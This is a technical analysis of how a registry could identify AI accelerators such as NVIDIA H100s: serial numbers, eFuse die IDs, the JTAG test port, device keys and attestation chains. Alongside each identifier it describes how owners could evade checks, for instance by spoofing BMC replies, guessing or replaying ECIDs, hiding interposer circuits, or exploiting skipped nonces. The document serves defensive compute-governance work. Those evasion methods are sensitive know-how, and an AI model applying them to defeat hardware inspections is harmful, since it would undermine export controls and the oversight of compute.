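The owner still holds the BMC's passwords and installs its updates. Many makers sign BMC firmware so that the controller rejects altered versions, but an owner may not need to alter the firmware to fake a serial number. Someone reading a BMC over a network sees only the replies from a certain address, and the owner can assign that address to another computer. NVIDIA's example command for fetching serial numbers turns off the check of the BMC's security certificate. That is a common shortcut on a private network, but an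 inspector who copied the command could not tell which machine had replied.

Reading the serial number through the BMC also doesn't protect against a rewritten infoROM. If the BMC and the driver both get the serial number from the same memory, both will report the same false number.

### Virtual, duplicate and invented GPUs

Some ordinary uses of GPUs produce several UUIDs for one physical device. An owner can divide an NVIDIA data-center GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own UUID, which lasts only as long as the partition does. By deleting partitions and creating new ones, the owner can generate any number of genuine UUIDs from a single GPU. Virtual GPUs, which share one accelerator among several virtual machines, also have their own UUIDs. A registry that treated every UUID as a separate accelerator would count some accelerators many times.

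Server identifiers sometimes repeat by accident. Some makers have shipped main boards with "To be filled by O.E.M." where the serial number should be, or with the same default UUID on every board. Copying a virtual machine can also copy its system UUID. Treating every duplicate in a registry as fraud would therefore lead to false accusations against many honest owners.

Someone who rents a cloud GPU can verify even less than an inspector on site, because the provider's software determines what hardware the virtual machine detects. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) consider a customer who can run programs on a rented GPU but can't read its serial number or obtain a signed answer. A dishonest provider could substitute another accelerator, move the job after the customer's first check, or replay evidence from elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay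 propose measuring the hardware's physical behavior instead of relying on what the provider reports.

Online games have dealt with falsified identifiers for years, because banned players return with new accounts. FACEIT, a competitive gaming platform, recognizes their computers by the MAC addresses and the serial number of the first disk. According to *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (2024), its software runs inside the operating system's kernel, continuously watches for attempts to change those values, and reports them to FACEIT's server. The paper rates this method as weaker than that of a rival product, Vanguard. FACEIT needs this constant monitoring even though it can require players to install its kernel software to play, an advantage that a chip inspectorate would rarely have.

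The largest documented case with GPUs involves io.net, a company that rents out computing power from GPUs that other people connect to its network. It rewarded suppliers, which gave them a reason to connect GPUs that didn't exist. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said in a post quoted in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* that people tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs in April 2024. Shadid said the company spent several days trying to separate real devices from fake ones. Some suppliers of real GPUs dropped off the network during this time and had to rejoin.

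The figure comes from a company that was answering critics who doubted its published GPU counts, so it may not be exact. The basic admission is credible because it was embarrassing for a business that sells access to GPUs. Chainspot reports that Shadid also said people were selling virtualized GPUs and other services for faking devices on the network. A supplier could therefore buy a way to fake devices without having the skill to write the software.

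People noticed the fakes partly because there were so many. An owner who copied a few hundred serial numbers to hide a sale would not cause such a spike.

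## Identifiers burned into the chip's fuses

The chipmaker burns the electronic chip ID (ECID) into fuses on the same die that does the computing. Unlike the serial number in a module's flash memory, which can be rewritten, the ECID is written only once, and no cable or service tool can erase it. That makes it the hardest of the plain numbers to change. But an inspector still has to read it from the chip, and the owner may be able to interfere with that reading.

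### How an eFuse works

An eFuse is a tiny strip of conducting material whose resistance a chip can permanently raise by passing a strong current through it. Each fuse stores one bit, which a sensing circuit typically reads as 0 if the fuse is intact and 1 if it isn't.

Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer (2002), in *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides*, described the original design, developed at IBM and Infineon. Their fuse was a strip of polysilicon about 1.2 micrometers long, coated with cobalt silicide, which conducts well. They programmed it with a pulse of about 10 milliamperes lasting 200 microseconds, which heated the strip to an estimated 850°C. At such high current densities, the flowing electrons push atoms along with them. Engineers usually try to prevent this effect, called electromigration, because it wears out wiring. In the fuse, it moved the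 cobalt from one end to the other, which raised the resistance from about 120 ohms to a few million.

Reversing this would take another strong current to push the cobalt back, and the strip now conducts too poorly to carry one. Kothandaraman and colleagues point out that the reading circuit can't drive enough current through a programmed fuse to undo the programming. A later pulse can still program an intact fuse, so a group of fuses can gain 1s but never lose them.

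Chips with metal transistor gates no longer have the polysilicon layer that the first eFuses used, so manufacturers switched to metal strips. Gibb's *A Look at Metal eFuses* (2015) reports that TechInsights, which takes chips apart, found metal eFuses in an Intel processor from about 2009 and in a chip from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most AI accelerators. Synopsys' *Scalability, Security and Reliability with One-Time Programmable Non-Volatile Memory* also states that they are programmed by electromigration. Besides identifiers, eFuses can hold configuration settings and the secrets from which device keys are derived.

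Older chips used fuses that had to be cut with a laser before packaging. An eFuse needs only electricity, so it can be programmed even after the chip is packaged and in the field, according to IEEE's *eFuse*.

### How a die gets its number

The number starts as a record of where the die came from:

1. The foundry processes wafers in batches called lots, usually of 25, and gives each lot a code.
2. Before a saw cuts the wafer, test equipment touches fine probes to each die to find out whether it works. The equipment knows the lot, the wafer and the die's position in the grid.
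3. The equipment converts these facts into binary and programs one fuse for every 1.
4. The die goes into a package and then onto a module, and the number goes with it.
5. When the finished chip starts, it senses its fuses and typically copies the values into registers, small stores that software or test equipment can read.

Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes this arrangement in one of the company's chips. During the first device test, the company programs in a 64-bit number that holds the lot, wafer and coordinates. Chipmakers do this mainly to trace faults. If the chips failing in customers' machines all come from the edge of a few wafers, engineers know where to look for the cause.

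NVIDIA has published a detailed layout of the chip ID in its Tegra processors, which it makes for tablets and embedded devices. The layout appears in U-Boot, an open-source program that starts small computers, in code that assembles a 64-bit ID from separate groups of fuses. A much newer NVIDIA chip seems to use the same layout. In June 2025, a user posted a log from NVIDIA's diagnostic program MODS in the Polish hardware forum thread *Zdrutowane przez Pentiuma*. The log, for a damaged GeForce RTX 4060 Ti consumer card, shows the ECID both as "TSMC-U2G992-23_x8_y8" and as a raw 96-bit value. Splitting the raw value into fields of the same widths as Tegra's gives the values in the readable version.

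| Field | Bits in the Tegra ID | Value in the RTX 4060 Ti log |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | 4 | Not part of the ECID |
| Vendor | 4 | 1, shown as TSMC |
| Factory | 6 | 30, shown as U |
| Lot | 26, compressed from 30 in the fuses | 2G992 |
| Wafer | 6 | 23 |
| Horizontal position | 9 | 8 |
| Vertical position | 9 | 8 |

### What IEEE 1149.1-2013 specifies

Cankaya calls the ECID an industry standard and cites IEEE 1149.1-2013, the current version of a standard for testing chips on finished circuit boards. Engineers usually call the standard JTAG, after the group that began drafting it in the 1980s. It defines a test access port with two signals that carry data in and out one bit at a time, a clock, a signal that selects what the test circuitry does next, and an optional reset.

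To use the port, an inspector connects an adapter and shifts in the binary code of an instruction. *IEEE Std. 1149.1* explains that the instruction selects one of the chip's registers, and the adapter then shifts out the contents. The IDCODE instruction has long returned the manufacturer, part number and version, which are the same for every chip of a model. The 2013 revision added ECIDCODE, which returns a number for the individual chip.

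The standard is poor evidence that a particular accelerator has an ECID. The revision (IEEE, 2013) makes ECIDCODE optional, along with everything else it introduced, and use of any IEEE standard is voluntary. A chip can comply fully and have no ECID that the port can read, and many chips had die IDs before the standard mentioned them.

C.J. Clark, who chaired the working group and ran a company selling test technology, told IEEE-USA InSight that most digital chips might realistically have an ECID within five years of the standard gaining a foothold. Clark's main concern was dealers who re-mark cheap chips as better ones. One Florida firm had sold more than $15 million worth of such chips to the US Defense Department. A buyer with a reader costing less than $250 could compare the number in the silicon with the marking on the package. This check is well suited to catching re-marked chips because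 the counterfeiter changes only the marking and the buyer has the chip in hand.

### Which accelerator makers document a die ID

Intel gives the clearest description in *System Management Interface Tool (hl-smi)*, the manual for its Gaudi accelerators. The UUID contains the factory, lot, wafer and coordinates of the die. The manual's example, 00P1-HL2000B0-14-P63B83-04-08-10, belongs to a die from lot P63B83, wafer 4, at position 8, 10. Anyone who can run the tool on the server can read the UUID without using the test port.

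Huawei's management software reports die IDs too, and the *Interface List* for its Atlas 350 accelerator card includes a function for reading one. The BMC on some servers can also read die IDs, using a command that openUBMC's *Get Chip DIEID Info* (2025) specifies for chips from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company. Neither page explains what a die ID encodes.

NVIDIA's public manuals for data-center GPUs describe a per-device identifier (PDI) but not an ECID. The forum log shows different numbers for the PDI and ECID of the same GPU, so the PDI isn't just the ECID under another name, although NVIDIA could calculate one from the other. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists what a verifier can learn from the company's attestation service, includes a "universal entity ID" and, in an older version, the UUID, but not the chip's lot or wafer.

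NVIDIA's data-center GPUs very likely have an ECID, since its tablet chips and consumer cards do. TSMC also makes the data-center GPUs, and NVIDIA has more reason to trace faults in a part that costs tens of thousands of dollars. However, the direct evidence of an ECID in a recent NVIDIA GPU is one log from a broken gaming card. Cankaya's broader claim that all modern processors have such a number is plausible, but the standard doesn't establish it.

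The log also shows that software can read an ECID without access to the test port, which Cankaya writes is required. MODS read this one inside an ordinary PC, from a card that crashed whenever its owner tried to install the normal driver, and printed it before stopping with an error. NVIDIA doesn't offer MODS to the public, although repairers evidently have copies, so an inspectorate would need either NVIDIA's help or a new function in the company's ordinary tools.

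### Whether the test port works on a finished module

An inspector who uses the test port bypasses the server's operating system and driver, which the owner controls. Cankaya assumes that an inspector can do this on a finished accelerator by connecting a standard adapter to the board's test pins, but gives no example of anyone doing it on a data-center GPU. There are several reasons to doubt that assumption.

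The port is a security risk because the standard's test logic can observe or change what a circuit does during normal operation, which could expose a customer's data or the chip's secrets. Makers of secure chips therefore commonly disable much of the port before shipping. NVIDIA's attestation claims include a field that reports whether a GPU's "debug facilities" are on or off, so the company evidently thinks customers would want to rule out debugging access. NVIDIA doesn't say whether these facilities include the test port, or whether a locked port would still return an ID. Some designers block the dangerous instructions but leave the identity ones working.

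The port may also not behave as the standard describes. Since 1993 the standard has allowed chips that switch between standard behavior and some other test method. An inspector might need to know which signals select the standard mode, and the maker may keep that confidential. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of the security system in NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (which include the H100), describes the lack of public specifications as a serious obstacle even for specialists.

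A maker may leave the port's signals unconnected on production modules, or run them to contacts that sit underneath the module once it's installed. The chip must also have power, so an inspector couldn't read a boxed module in a warehouse with only a $250 adapter. The module would have to be in a running server with its test contacts exposed, or on a special test bench.

None of this proves that the port is inactive on an H100 or a B300. NVIDIA could settle the question with a short statement, and a good electronics laboratory could probably settle it in a few days by sacrificing a module. Until somebody does, a registry shouldn't depend on the port being inactive.

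| Way of reading a die ID | Public evidence on AI accelerators | What the owner can interfere with |
|---|---|---|
| Test port | None | The wiring between the port and the adapter |
| Ordinary management software | Intel Gaudi, Huawei Ascend | The operating system, driver and tool |
| Maker's diagnostic program | An NVIDIA consumer card | The computer that runs it, unless the inspector brings the software |
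| BMC | Some servers with HiSilicon chips | The BMC and its network connection |

### Altering the number

Cankaya argues, mostly correctly, that an attacker with electrical access could corrupt an ECID by programming more fuses but couldn't choose the result. For example, the wafer number in the forum log is 23, or 010111 in binary. Programming more fuses can only change 0s to 1s, which would turn 23 into 31, 55 or 63. A lot normally has 25 wafers, so a registry could recognize all three as impossible.

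Other values give an attacker more options. Wafer 16 is stored as 010000, and changing 0s to 1s can turn it into any wafer number from 17 to 25. A die's recorded column could also be changed from 8 to 9. An attacker who could program the ID fuses might therefore give some dies another die's valid number, but never an arbitrary one.

A designer can easily close this gap by storing a second copy of the ID with every bit inverted. An attacker who changes a 0 to a 1 in one copy would then have to change the matching 1 to a 0 in the other, which is impossible with these fuses. Many chips also have a lock that prevents further programming of the ID fuses once the factory has finished. NVIDIA hasn't published whether its GPUs have either protection. The ECID in the log contains no inverted copy, but the fuses may include check bits that the program doesn't display.

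To change a 1 back to a 0, an attacker must rebuild or bypass the circuit, usually with a focused ion beam, which can cut and deposit metal at a scale far below a micrometer. These machines cost on the order of a million dollars, but commercial laboratories rent them by the hour. The work requires a skilled operator, detailed knowledge of the chip's layout and often several attempts, each of which could damage an expensive accelerator. A state could do this to a few chips, but disguising thousands this way would be impractical.

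Cankaya expects the work to leave traces, because the attacker has to open the package, often with acid, and close it again. Analysis laboratories can check for signs of reassembly, and a very sensitive surface test might find acid residue, although Cankaya found no published demonstration of such a test detecting tampering. An attack on a large GPU might not need acid, because the compute die normally sits face down with its bare back against the heat sink, and an attacker could grind through the silicon from behind. The thinned silicon would itself be a trace, but an inspector would have to remove the heat sink and examine the die to find it.

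Register values are easier to change than the fuses. If a chip copies its fuse values into registers at startup, and firmware can overwrite those registers, altered firmware could report a different number without any change to the fuses. Signed firmware makes this difficult, and a designer can also make the registers read-only.

### Copying and guessing the number

An owner who wants to fool a registry has little reason to alter the fuses, because anyone who has read an ECID can repeat it. On a Gaudi server, a modified driver could report the lot and wafer of an accelerator that has already gone abroad, with about as much effort as falsifying any other software-reported number. The driver can use a recorded reading, so it doesn't need to relay a live one from the original chip.

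An inspector at the test port is harder to deceive, but a small circuit hidden between the contacts and the chip could respond in the chip's place. The parts would cost tens of dollars, and the owner would have to fit a circuit to every module that might be inspected. An inspector could find the circuit by removing the module and tracing the wiring, but probably wouldn't find it by plugging an adapter into a convenient connector on the server.

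Substitution costs more because the fake device also has to look like an accelerator. A cheap computer inside a dummy server could report an ECID as easily as a serial number. Putting a cheaper genuine GPU in the casing works less well, because its ECID would contain the manufacturing lot of a different product. A registry could detect the mismatch if it had the foundry's list of lots.

The attacker may not even need to read the number first, because an ECID describes a place on a wafer and wafers have a regular layout. The H100's compute die has an area of 814 square millimeters. A standard formula for the number of whole dies on a round wafer of diameter *d*, when each die has area *S*, is

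*N* ≈ π*d*²/(4*S*) − π*d*/√(2*S*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the partial dies around the edge. With *d* = 300 millimeters and *S* = 814 square millimeters, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 sites. A lot of 25 wafers has about 1,575 sites. Someone who knows one ECID from the lot and how the foundry numbers the grid can generate nearly all the others in a fraction of a second. If 80 percent of the dies ended up in products, four out of five guesses would match a real accelerator.

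Guessing the lot is only a little harder. Five characters, each a digit or one of 26 letters, allow about 60 million codes. If the codes were random, a production run of a million H100 dies would use at least 635 of them, and a blind guess would match one about once in 95,000 tries. Foundries probably don't assign the codes at random. For example, both sample lots in Intel's manual begin with P63. Anyone able to read an accelerator's ECID could also get a genuine lot code from a used one bought online.

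An owner could use a guessed number to give an unregistered accelerator a believable identity. A malicious owner could report the numbers of other people's chips, which would create duplicates and put honest owners under suspicion. Replacing the listed IDs with hashes, which are fixed-length codes calculated from each ID, wouldn't help much. There are only about 95 billion combinations of lot code and die site, and one modern GPU can calculate billions of hashes per second, so an attacker could test them all within minutes. To prevent this, the registry would have to mix a secret value into each hash.

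These weaknesses matter little when an inspector reads the ECID from the chip with trusted equipment. The ECID then has a clear advantage over a board serial number, because it stays with the die if a repair shop moves the package to another board. A registry would have to record two ECIDs for each Blackwell Ultra GPU, one per compute die, or an owner could dispute which one counts.

### Fuses programmed after manufacture

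Some fuses can be programmed after a GPU leaves the factory. In an advisory about its Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA describes a repair for faulty HBM3, the stacked memory beside the compute die. When a customer reports a fault, diagnostics are run before the GPU goes back to NVIDIA, and they can permanently switch off a bad memory channel by programming fuses. The GPU then keeps working normally, which avoids an unnecessary return.

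The repair also affected attestation. A GPU's signed report includes measurements, values that represent its firmware and configuration, and a verifier compares them with the values NVIDIA expects. Switching off a memory channel changed some of these measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 didn't recognize the change as legitimate, so attestation could fail with a message about mismatched measurements. NVIDIA told customers to update the driver and stressed that these failures didn't indicate a security problem.

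The customers in this case had done nothing wrong, and their GPUs were genuine. A registry operator who treated every failed check as evidence of tampering would still have accused them. To avoid this, the operator would need the maker to disclose each legitimate repair method, preferably before the first repaired GPU is inspected.

The advisory also shows that a Hopper GPU still has working circuits for programming fuses after it leaves the factory, and that diagnostic software can operate them. NVIDIA doesn't say whether those circuits can reach the fuses that hold the ECID. If they can, and no lock prevents further programming, an attacker with the right software could corrupt an ECID without a laboratory.

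## Device keys and certificates

A device key, unlike an ECID, stays secret even when a chip uses it to identify itself. Each of NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs has such a key and a certificate for it, and a procedure called attestation checks both. NVIDIA designed attestation for cloud customers, who want to know that a rented GPU is genuine and properly configured before they load private data onto it. A chip registry could use it too but, unlike a cloud customer, would also have to connect the key to a particular board in its records.

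### How signatures and certificates work

To use public-key signatures, a signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a related public key. NVIDIA's GPUs use elliptic-curve keys. The private key is a large random number *d*, and the public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a mathematical curve and *dG* is the sum of *d* copies of *G*. A computer can calculate *Q* from *d* in a fraction of a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover *d* from *Q* in a practical time. To sign a message, the signer combines *d* with a hash of the message. Anyone with *Q* can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

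A device certificate is a small file that contains the device's public key, some identifying details and the maker's signature over all of it. The maker's signing key has its own certificate, signed with a higher key, and so on up to a root certificate, which is signed with its own key. The issuer also gives each certificate a serial number, which identifies the file and needn't match the serial number on the board.

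### The keys inside an H100

Most of what outsiders know about NVIDIA's device keys comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which reconstructs the system from experiments on H100s, open-source driver code and NVIDIA's patents. The GPU uses two keys.

NVIDIA burns a permanent device identity key into the GPU's fuses during manufacturing and issues a certificate for its public half. According to the patents, only SEC2, a small processor on the GPU, can read the private half.

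When it starts, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements (hashes) of certain firmware. It signs a certificate for that key with its device identity key, then signs its reports with the attestation key.

The study's earlier version, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describes the measured input as certain security fuses, not firmware. Under either description, the attestation key could change during the GPU's life, while the device identity key stays the same. A registry should therefore record the public half of the device identity key.

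Altered firmware could misuse these keys to sign false measurements, so the GPU has to check its firmware first. Each of its security processors runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Some boards also have a Microchip controller outside the GPU that checks the first processor's firmware.

The researchers obtained real certificates and reports by intercepting calls inside NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools, so the certificate chain is well established. The process on the die is less certain. SEC2 produces the report according to NVIDIA's patents, but a different processor does according to one of the company's talks. The researchers think this doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the part of the GPU that users have to trust anyway. However, the claim that nothing else can read the fused key comes from NVIDIA's patents, not from an examination of the silicon.

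### One check, step by step

The verifier is a program that the customer trusts. In the H100 experiments it ran inside a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the server's owner. It works as follows:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and its device identity key. NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, which cover the provisioner (the authority that certified this GPU), the GPU model and the root.
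2. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. Otherwise, someone who controlled the driver could supply a complete but fake chain.
3. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The verifier sends the GPU its random challenge, called a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the board that starts the GPU.
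5. The verifier checks the nonce, then checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions of the driver and VBIOS, and compares the measurements with them.

Let *n* be the nonce that the verifier sent, *n*′ the nonce in the report, *m*₁ to *m*₆₄ the measurements, *v* the version details and *σ* the signature. *A* is the public attestation key, *D* the public device identity key, and *P*, *M* and *R* the public keys of the provisioner, the model and the root. *C*(*X*) is the certificate for key *X*, and *L*ᵢ is the list of values that NVIDIA allows for measurement *i*. The verifier accepts the GPU only if:

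- *n*′ = *n*
- *σ* is a valid signature over (*n*′, *m*₁, …, *m*₆₄, *v*) under *A*
- *C*(*A*) is valid under *D*, *C*(*D*) under *P*, *C*(*P*) under *M*, and *C*(*M*) under *R*
- *m*ᵢ is in *L*ᵢ for every measurement that has reference values
- NVIDIA has not revoked any certificate in the chain

The first two conditions prevent the owner from reusing an old report. With a 256-bit nonce, an owner who had saved a billion old reports would have about one chance in 10⁶⁸ that one of them matched the new nonce. The third condition prevents the owner from making up a key, since only NVIDIA can sign a certificate that chains to its root.

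The comparison with reference values covers only part of the GPU's state. A GPU has too many registers and too much memory to measure everything, so NVIDIA measures the firmware and a selection of important settings. Some records log security events or the user's own choices and have no reference value. The measurements describe the GPU's configuration, which should be the same on thousands of GPUs, so they don't help to tell one GPU from another.

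NVIDIA can withdraw its approval of a GPU after selling it by revoking a certificate. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a certificate can be valid, expired, invalid or revoked, and one that NVIDIA has only put on hold produces a warning. The revocation service's reply has its own nonce, which prevents anyone from reusing an old "good" reply for a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked. But the sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* turns off both the nonce and the check of the reply's signature, so an inspector who copied it could accept an old or forged reply.

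NVIDIA could also revoke the certificates of GPUs it knew were stolen or smuggled. Every verifier that checked the revocation service would then reject them. The GPUs would keep working, though, and a buyer who ran them in a private data center might never request an attestation report.

### What SPDM and DICE contribute

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF, defines the messages used in this process. A "requester" asks a device, the "responder", for its certificates, sends it a nonce and asks for signed measurements. The two can also agree on keys to encrypt their later traffic. On an H100, the requester is part of NVIDIA's driver and the responder runs on one of the GPU's processors.

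SPDM lets one verifier program query devices from many makers. The standard doesn't specify which root certificates the verifier should trust or how a device should protect its private key.

DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from the Trusted Computing Group, covers how a device derives its keys. The device starts with a secret *S* that is unique to the chip. Before running the first layer of firmware, *f*₁, it calculates

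*K*₁ = *F*(*S*, *H*(*f*₁))

where *H* is a hash and *F* is a function that nobody can run backward. The hardware then hides *S* until the next restart and gives *f*₁ only *K*₁. Before starting the second layer, *f*₁ calculates *K*₂ = *F*(*K*₁, *H*(*f*₂)), and so on. Each layer makes its signing key from the value it receives. If someone changes a layer of firmware, that layer gets a different key, for which the existing certificate is useless.

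For example, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, has a chain of six certificates, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. The top three come with the card's firmware image, and NVIDIA installs the fourth in write-protected memory during production. The card creates the fifth and sixth each time it starts. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterward. The sixth certificate's key signs the card's measurements.

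A shared standard doesn't guarantee compatibility. BlueField-3, for example, follows an early draft of DICE and puts its firmware hashes in a field that the official list reserves for a different kind of record, so a verifier written strictly to the current standard might misread them.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* doesn't use the name DICE, but the key derivation it describes for the H100 has the same form. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting attestation results, also includes a check of DICE records for NVIDIA GPUs. Its authors work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA.

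### What identifies the individual chip

The best identifier in the exchange is the public half of the device identity key. In practice, two GPUs with randomly chosen keys will never have the same key, and an owner can't claim another GPU's key without being able to sign with it. A registry could store a 32-byte hash of the key for each GPU.

The results that NVIDIA's verifier produces contain several other items that might serve:

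| Item | Names one GPU? | Usefulness for a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Public device identity key | Yes | Permanent, by NVIDIA's design |
| Public attestation key | Yes | May change with the GPU's firmware or security fuses |
| Universal entity ID | Yes | NVIDIA's list of results doesn't explain its source |
| GPU UUID | Yes | Present only in the oldest version of the results |
| Hardware model | No | Shows whether the GPU is the type that the owner declared |
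| Board serial number | Yes | Not among the listed results |
| ECID | One die | Not among the listed results |

A general standard for attestation results defines the universal entity ID and requires it to be permanent and unique to one device. NVIDIA could calculate it from the certificate, the ECID or something else. Until NVIDIA explains the source, a registry can use the ID as a name for the device but not to look up its die in TSMC's records.

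The published results alone are therefore not enough to match a signed answer from an NVIDIA GPU to the sticker on its board. NVIDIA may have the match in its factory records. A registry could also make the match itself by starting a server from trusted software and recording each module's certificate together with its board serial number.

NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card comes closer to what a registry needs. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists the measurements that the card signs, including a 92-byte record about debugging permissions that contains the upper 64 bits of the card's ECID. An owner would have to forge the card's signature to report a false ECID in that record. NVIDIA could presumably add a similar record to its GPUs in a firmware update.

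An ordinary verifier would ignore that record, because NVIDIA's reference files apply to every device of a model and leave out anything specific to one device, such as a serial number. A registry would need a verifier that extracted the ECID and compared it with its own list. The record may also be incomplete. It holds 64 bits, but the ECID in the broken RTX 4060 Ti was 96 bits long. If the network card's ECID is the same length, the record omits a third of it.

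Servers with NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs to one another, may offer another link. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional list of "PDIs" for the GPUs attached to a switch, and the GPU results have a similar list for switches. These pages expand PDI as "physical data interface", but NVIDIA's programming manual uses PDI for the per-device identifier that software can read from a GPU. If both mean the same number, a switch's attestation could identify the GPUs attached to it, and a registry could compare those identifiers with an ordinary software inventory.

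### Which generations and operating modes support it

NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the server's owner. On the H100, confidential computing can be set to on, off or "devtools", a developer mode that weakens some protections and appears in the signed report.

| Generation | Public evidence of GPU attestation |
|---|---|
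| Ampere (A100) | NVIDIA and Microsoft tested a partial version in a private preview |
| Hopper (H100) | Full support from 2023; the researchers tested it |
| Blackwell | Supported in attestation software and on the RTX Pro 6000 server card |
| Vera Rubin | NVIDIA advertises confidential computing for the whole NVL72 rack |

Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces software that collects evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a Dell server with eight Blackwell RTX Pro 6000 cards, all in confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA's list of attestation results still describes its architecture check as accepting only Ampere or Hopper, so that part of the documentation seems out of date.

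NVIDIA doesn't offer this mode on GeForce gaming cards. But the RTX Pro 6000 uses the same die design as the GeForce RTX 5090, so some gaming cards may contain the necessary circuits and even the keys. A registry that covered gaming cards would need NVIDIA to enable those circuits and keys.

The researchers' procedure requires confidential computing to be switched on and an AMD or Intel processor that supports confidential virtual machines. The GPU stores the confidential computing setting in a memory chip on its board and applies a change only after a reset, which wipes the GPU's memory. An inspector would therefore have to interrupt the work of any cluster that normally runs with confidential computing off. Many large clusters probably run this way, because encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU slows some jobs.

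Confidential computing support for multiple GPUs also came late. On the researchers' eight-GPU H100 server, the feature worked with only one GPU at a time, so they never tested a complete server. A registry would need to query all eight GPUs, because a valid response from one doesn't verify what is in the other seven sockets.

A second route may avoid the interruption. According to Kostal and colleagues, a GPU can answer infrastructure checks "out of band", meaning over management connections rather than through the customer's virtual machine. The draft labels each result with its purpose so that nobody can present a result from one kind of check as another. If GPUs answer this way with confidential computing off, a registry could challenge them while they work, which would be much more useful for inspections than the procedure designed for cloud customers.

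### Other certified keys in the server

An AI server contains several other parts with certified keys. These keys can help show which machine an accelerator is in, but none of them identifies the accelerator itself.

| Part | Who certifies its key | What the identity stays with |
|---|---|---|
| AMD server processor | AMD | The processor |
| Intel server processor | Intel | The processor or the combination of processors |
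| TPM, a small security chip | The TPM's maker, and sometimes the server's maker too | The TPM, usually attached to the main board |
| NVIDIA network card | NVIDIA, and optionally the customer | The card |
| NVIDIA external root of trust | NVIDIA only | A controller beside the part it protects |

AMD provides the most direct link between a signature and a particular chip. Its EPYC processors sign reports with a key derived from their firmware versions and a secret in the chip. The report normally contains a 64-byte chip ID, and AMD supplies the matching certificate to anyone who sends it that ID and the firmware versions. A firmware update changes the key but not the ID. Operators can hide the ID, and cloud companies can use a key that AMD issues to the company instead of to one processor.

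Intel's equivalent certificates also contain platform identifiers. Kostal and colleagues describe one, a 16-byte number that identifies a single physical platform. The server generates this number when it first sets up Intel's confidential-computing system, rather than receiving it at the factory. Repeating the setup would presumably create a new number, so it's a less reliable identifier than AMD's chip ID.

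A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) typically has separate keys for proving its origin and for signing. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes this arrangement for the switch trays in the company's large racks. The TPM's maker certifies an endorsement key that can only decrypt, so a verifier can test it by encrypting a secret with the public half and checking that the TPM recovers it. NVIDIA certifies a second key, which signs reports on the tray's startup software. NVIDIA uses different intermediate certificates for different manufacturing facilities, so the certificate chain can also show which facility gave the tray its identity. In many other servers the TPM is on a small plug-in card, which an owner can move to another machine in minutes.

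An external root of trust is a separate security controller that checks and reports on the firmware of a neighboring part. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists such controllers for the BMC, a programmable logic chip, the processor's startup firmware and the NVSwitches in a GB200 switch tray. The BMC collects their signed measurements over SPDM, and reading them requires a login. Because the key is in the controller, a workshop could in principle replace the switch chip beside it without changing the certified identity.

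The verifier must choose the nonce. On these trays, NVIDIA's command for requesting measurements makes the nonce optional, and the BMC generates one if the user leaves it out. An inspector who left it out would let equipment under the owner's control choose the nonce, and could then receive an old answer.

NVIDIA supports SPDM attestation on its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network chips, on BlueField-3 and on the NVLink 6 switch chip. A DGX B300 has a total of ten ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 cards, so its network equipment alone could provide ten signed attestation responses. If someone moved a GPU to another server but left the network cards in place, checking a registry that had recorded them together could reveal the new combination.

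Checking a GPU and a processor together doesn't necessarily prove they're in the same machine. In Intel's combined service, software collects separate evidence from each, and the GPU can be in a local or remote server. Kostal and colleagues include an optional field for whether all the parts are provably bound to each other, and one of its permitted values is "unknown". A registry used to establish which server holds a GPU should treat that value as a failure.

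### Caliptra and certificates from a second issuer

Verifying a GPU with any of NVIDIA's certificates requires trusting NVIDIA. A rival government might refuse to do so, because NVIDIA could certify keys that belong to no GPU, either by choice or because an agency compelled it. Two related projects partly solve this problem.

Caliptra is an open design for a small security block that chipmakers can build into their chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it and publish its circuit design and firmware, so outsiders can study how it handles its keys, which they can't do with NVIDIA's SEC2. They still have to trust that the factory built the published design.

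A Caliptra chip derives its keys in stages. The maker certifies the first identity key, which comes from a secret unique to the chip. The second identity key also depends on "field entropy", random values that a new owner can program into fuses when the chip arrives. Later keys also depend on the firmware. An attacker who extracted the original secret at the factory couldn't calculate the second identity key without the owner's random values.

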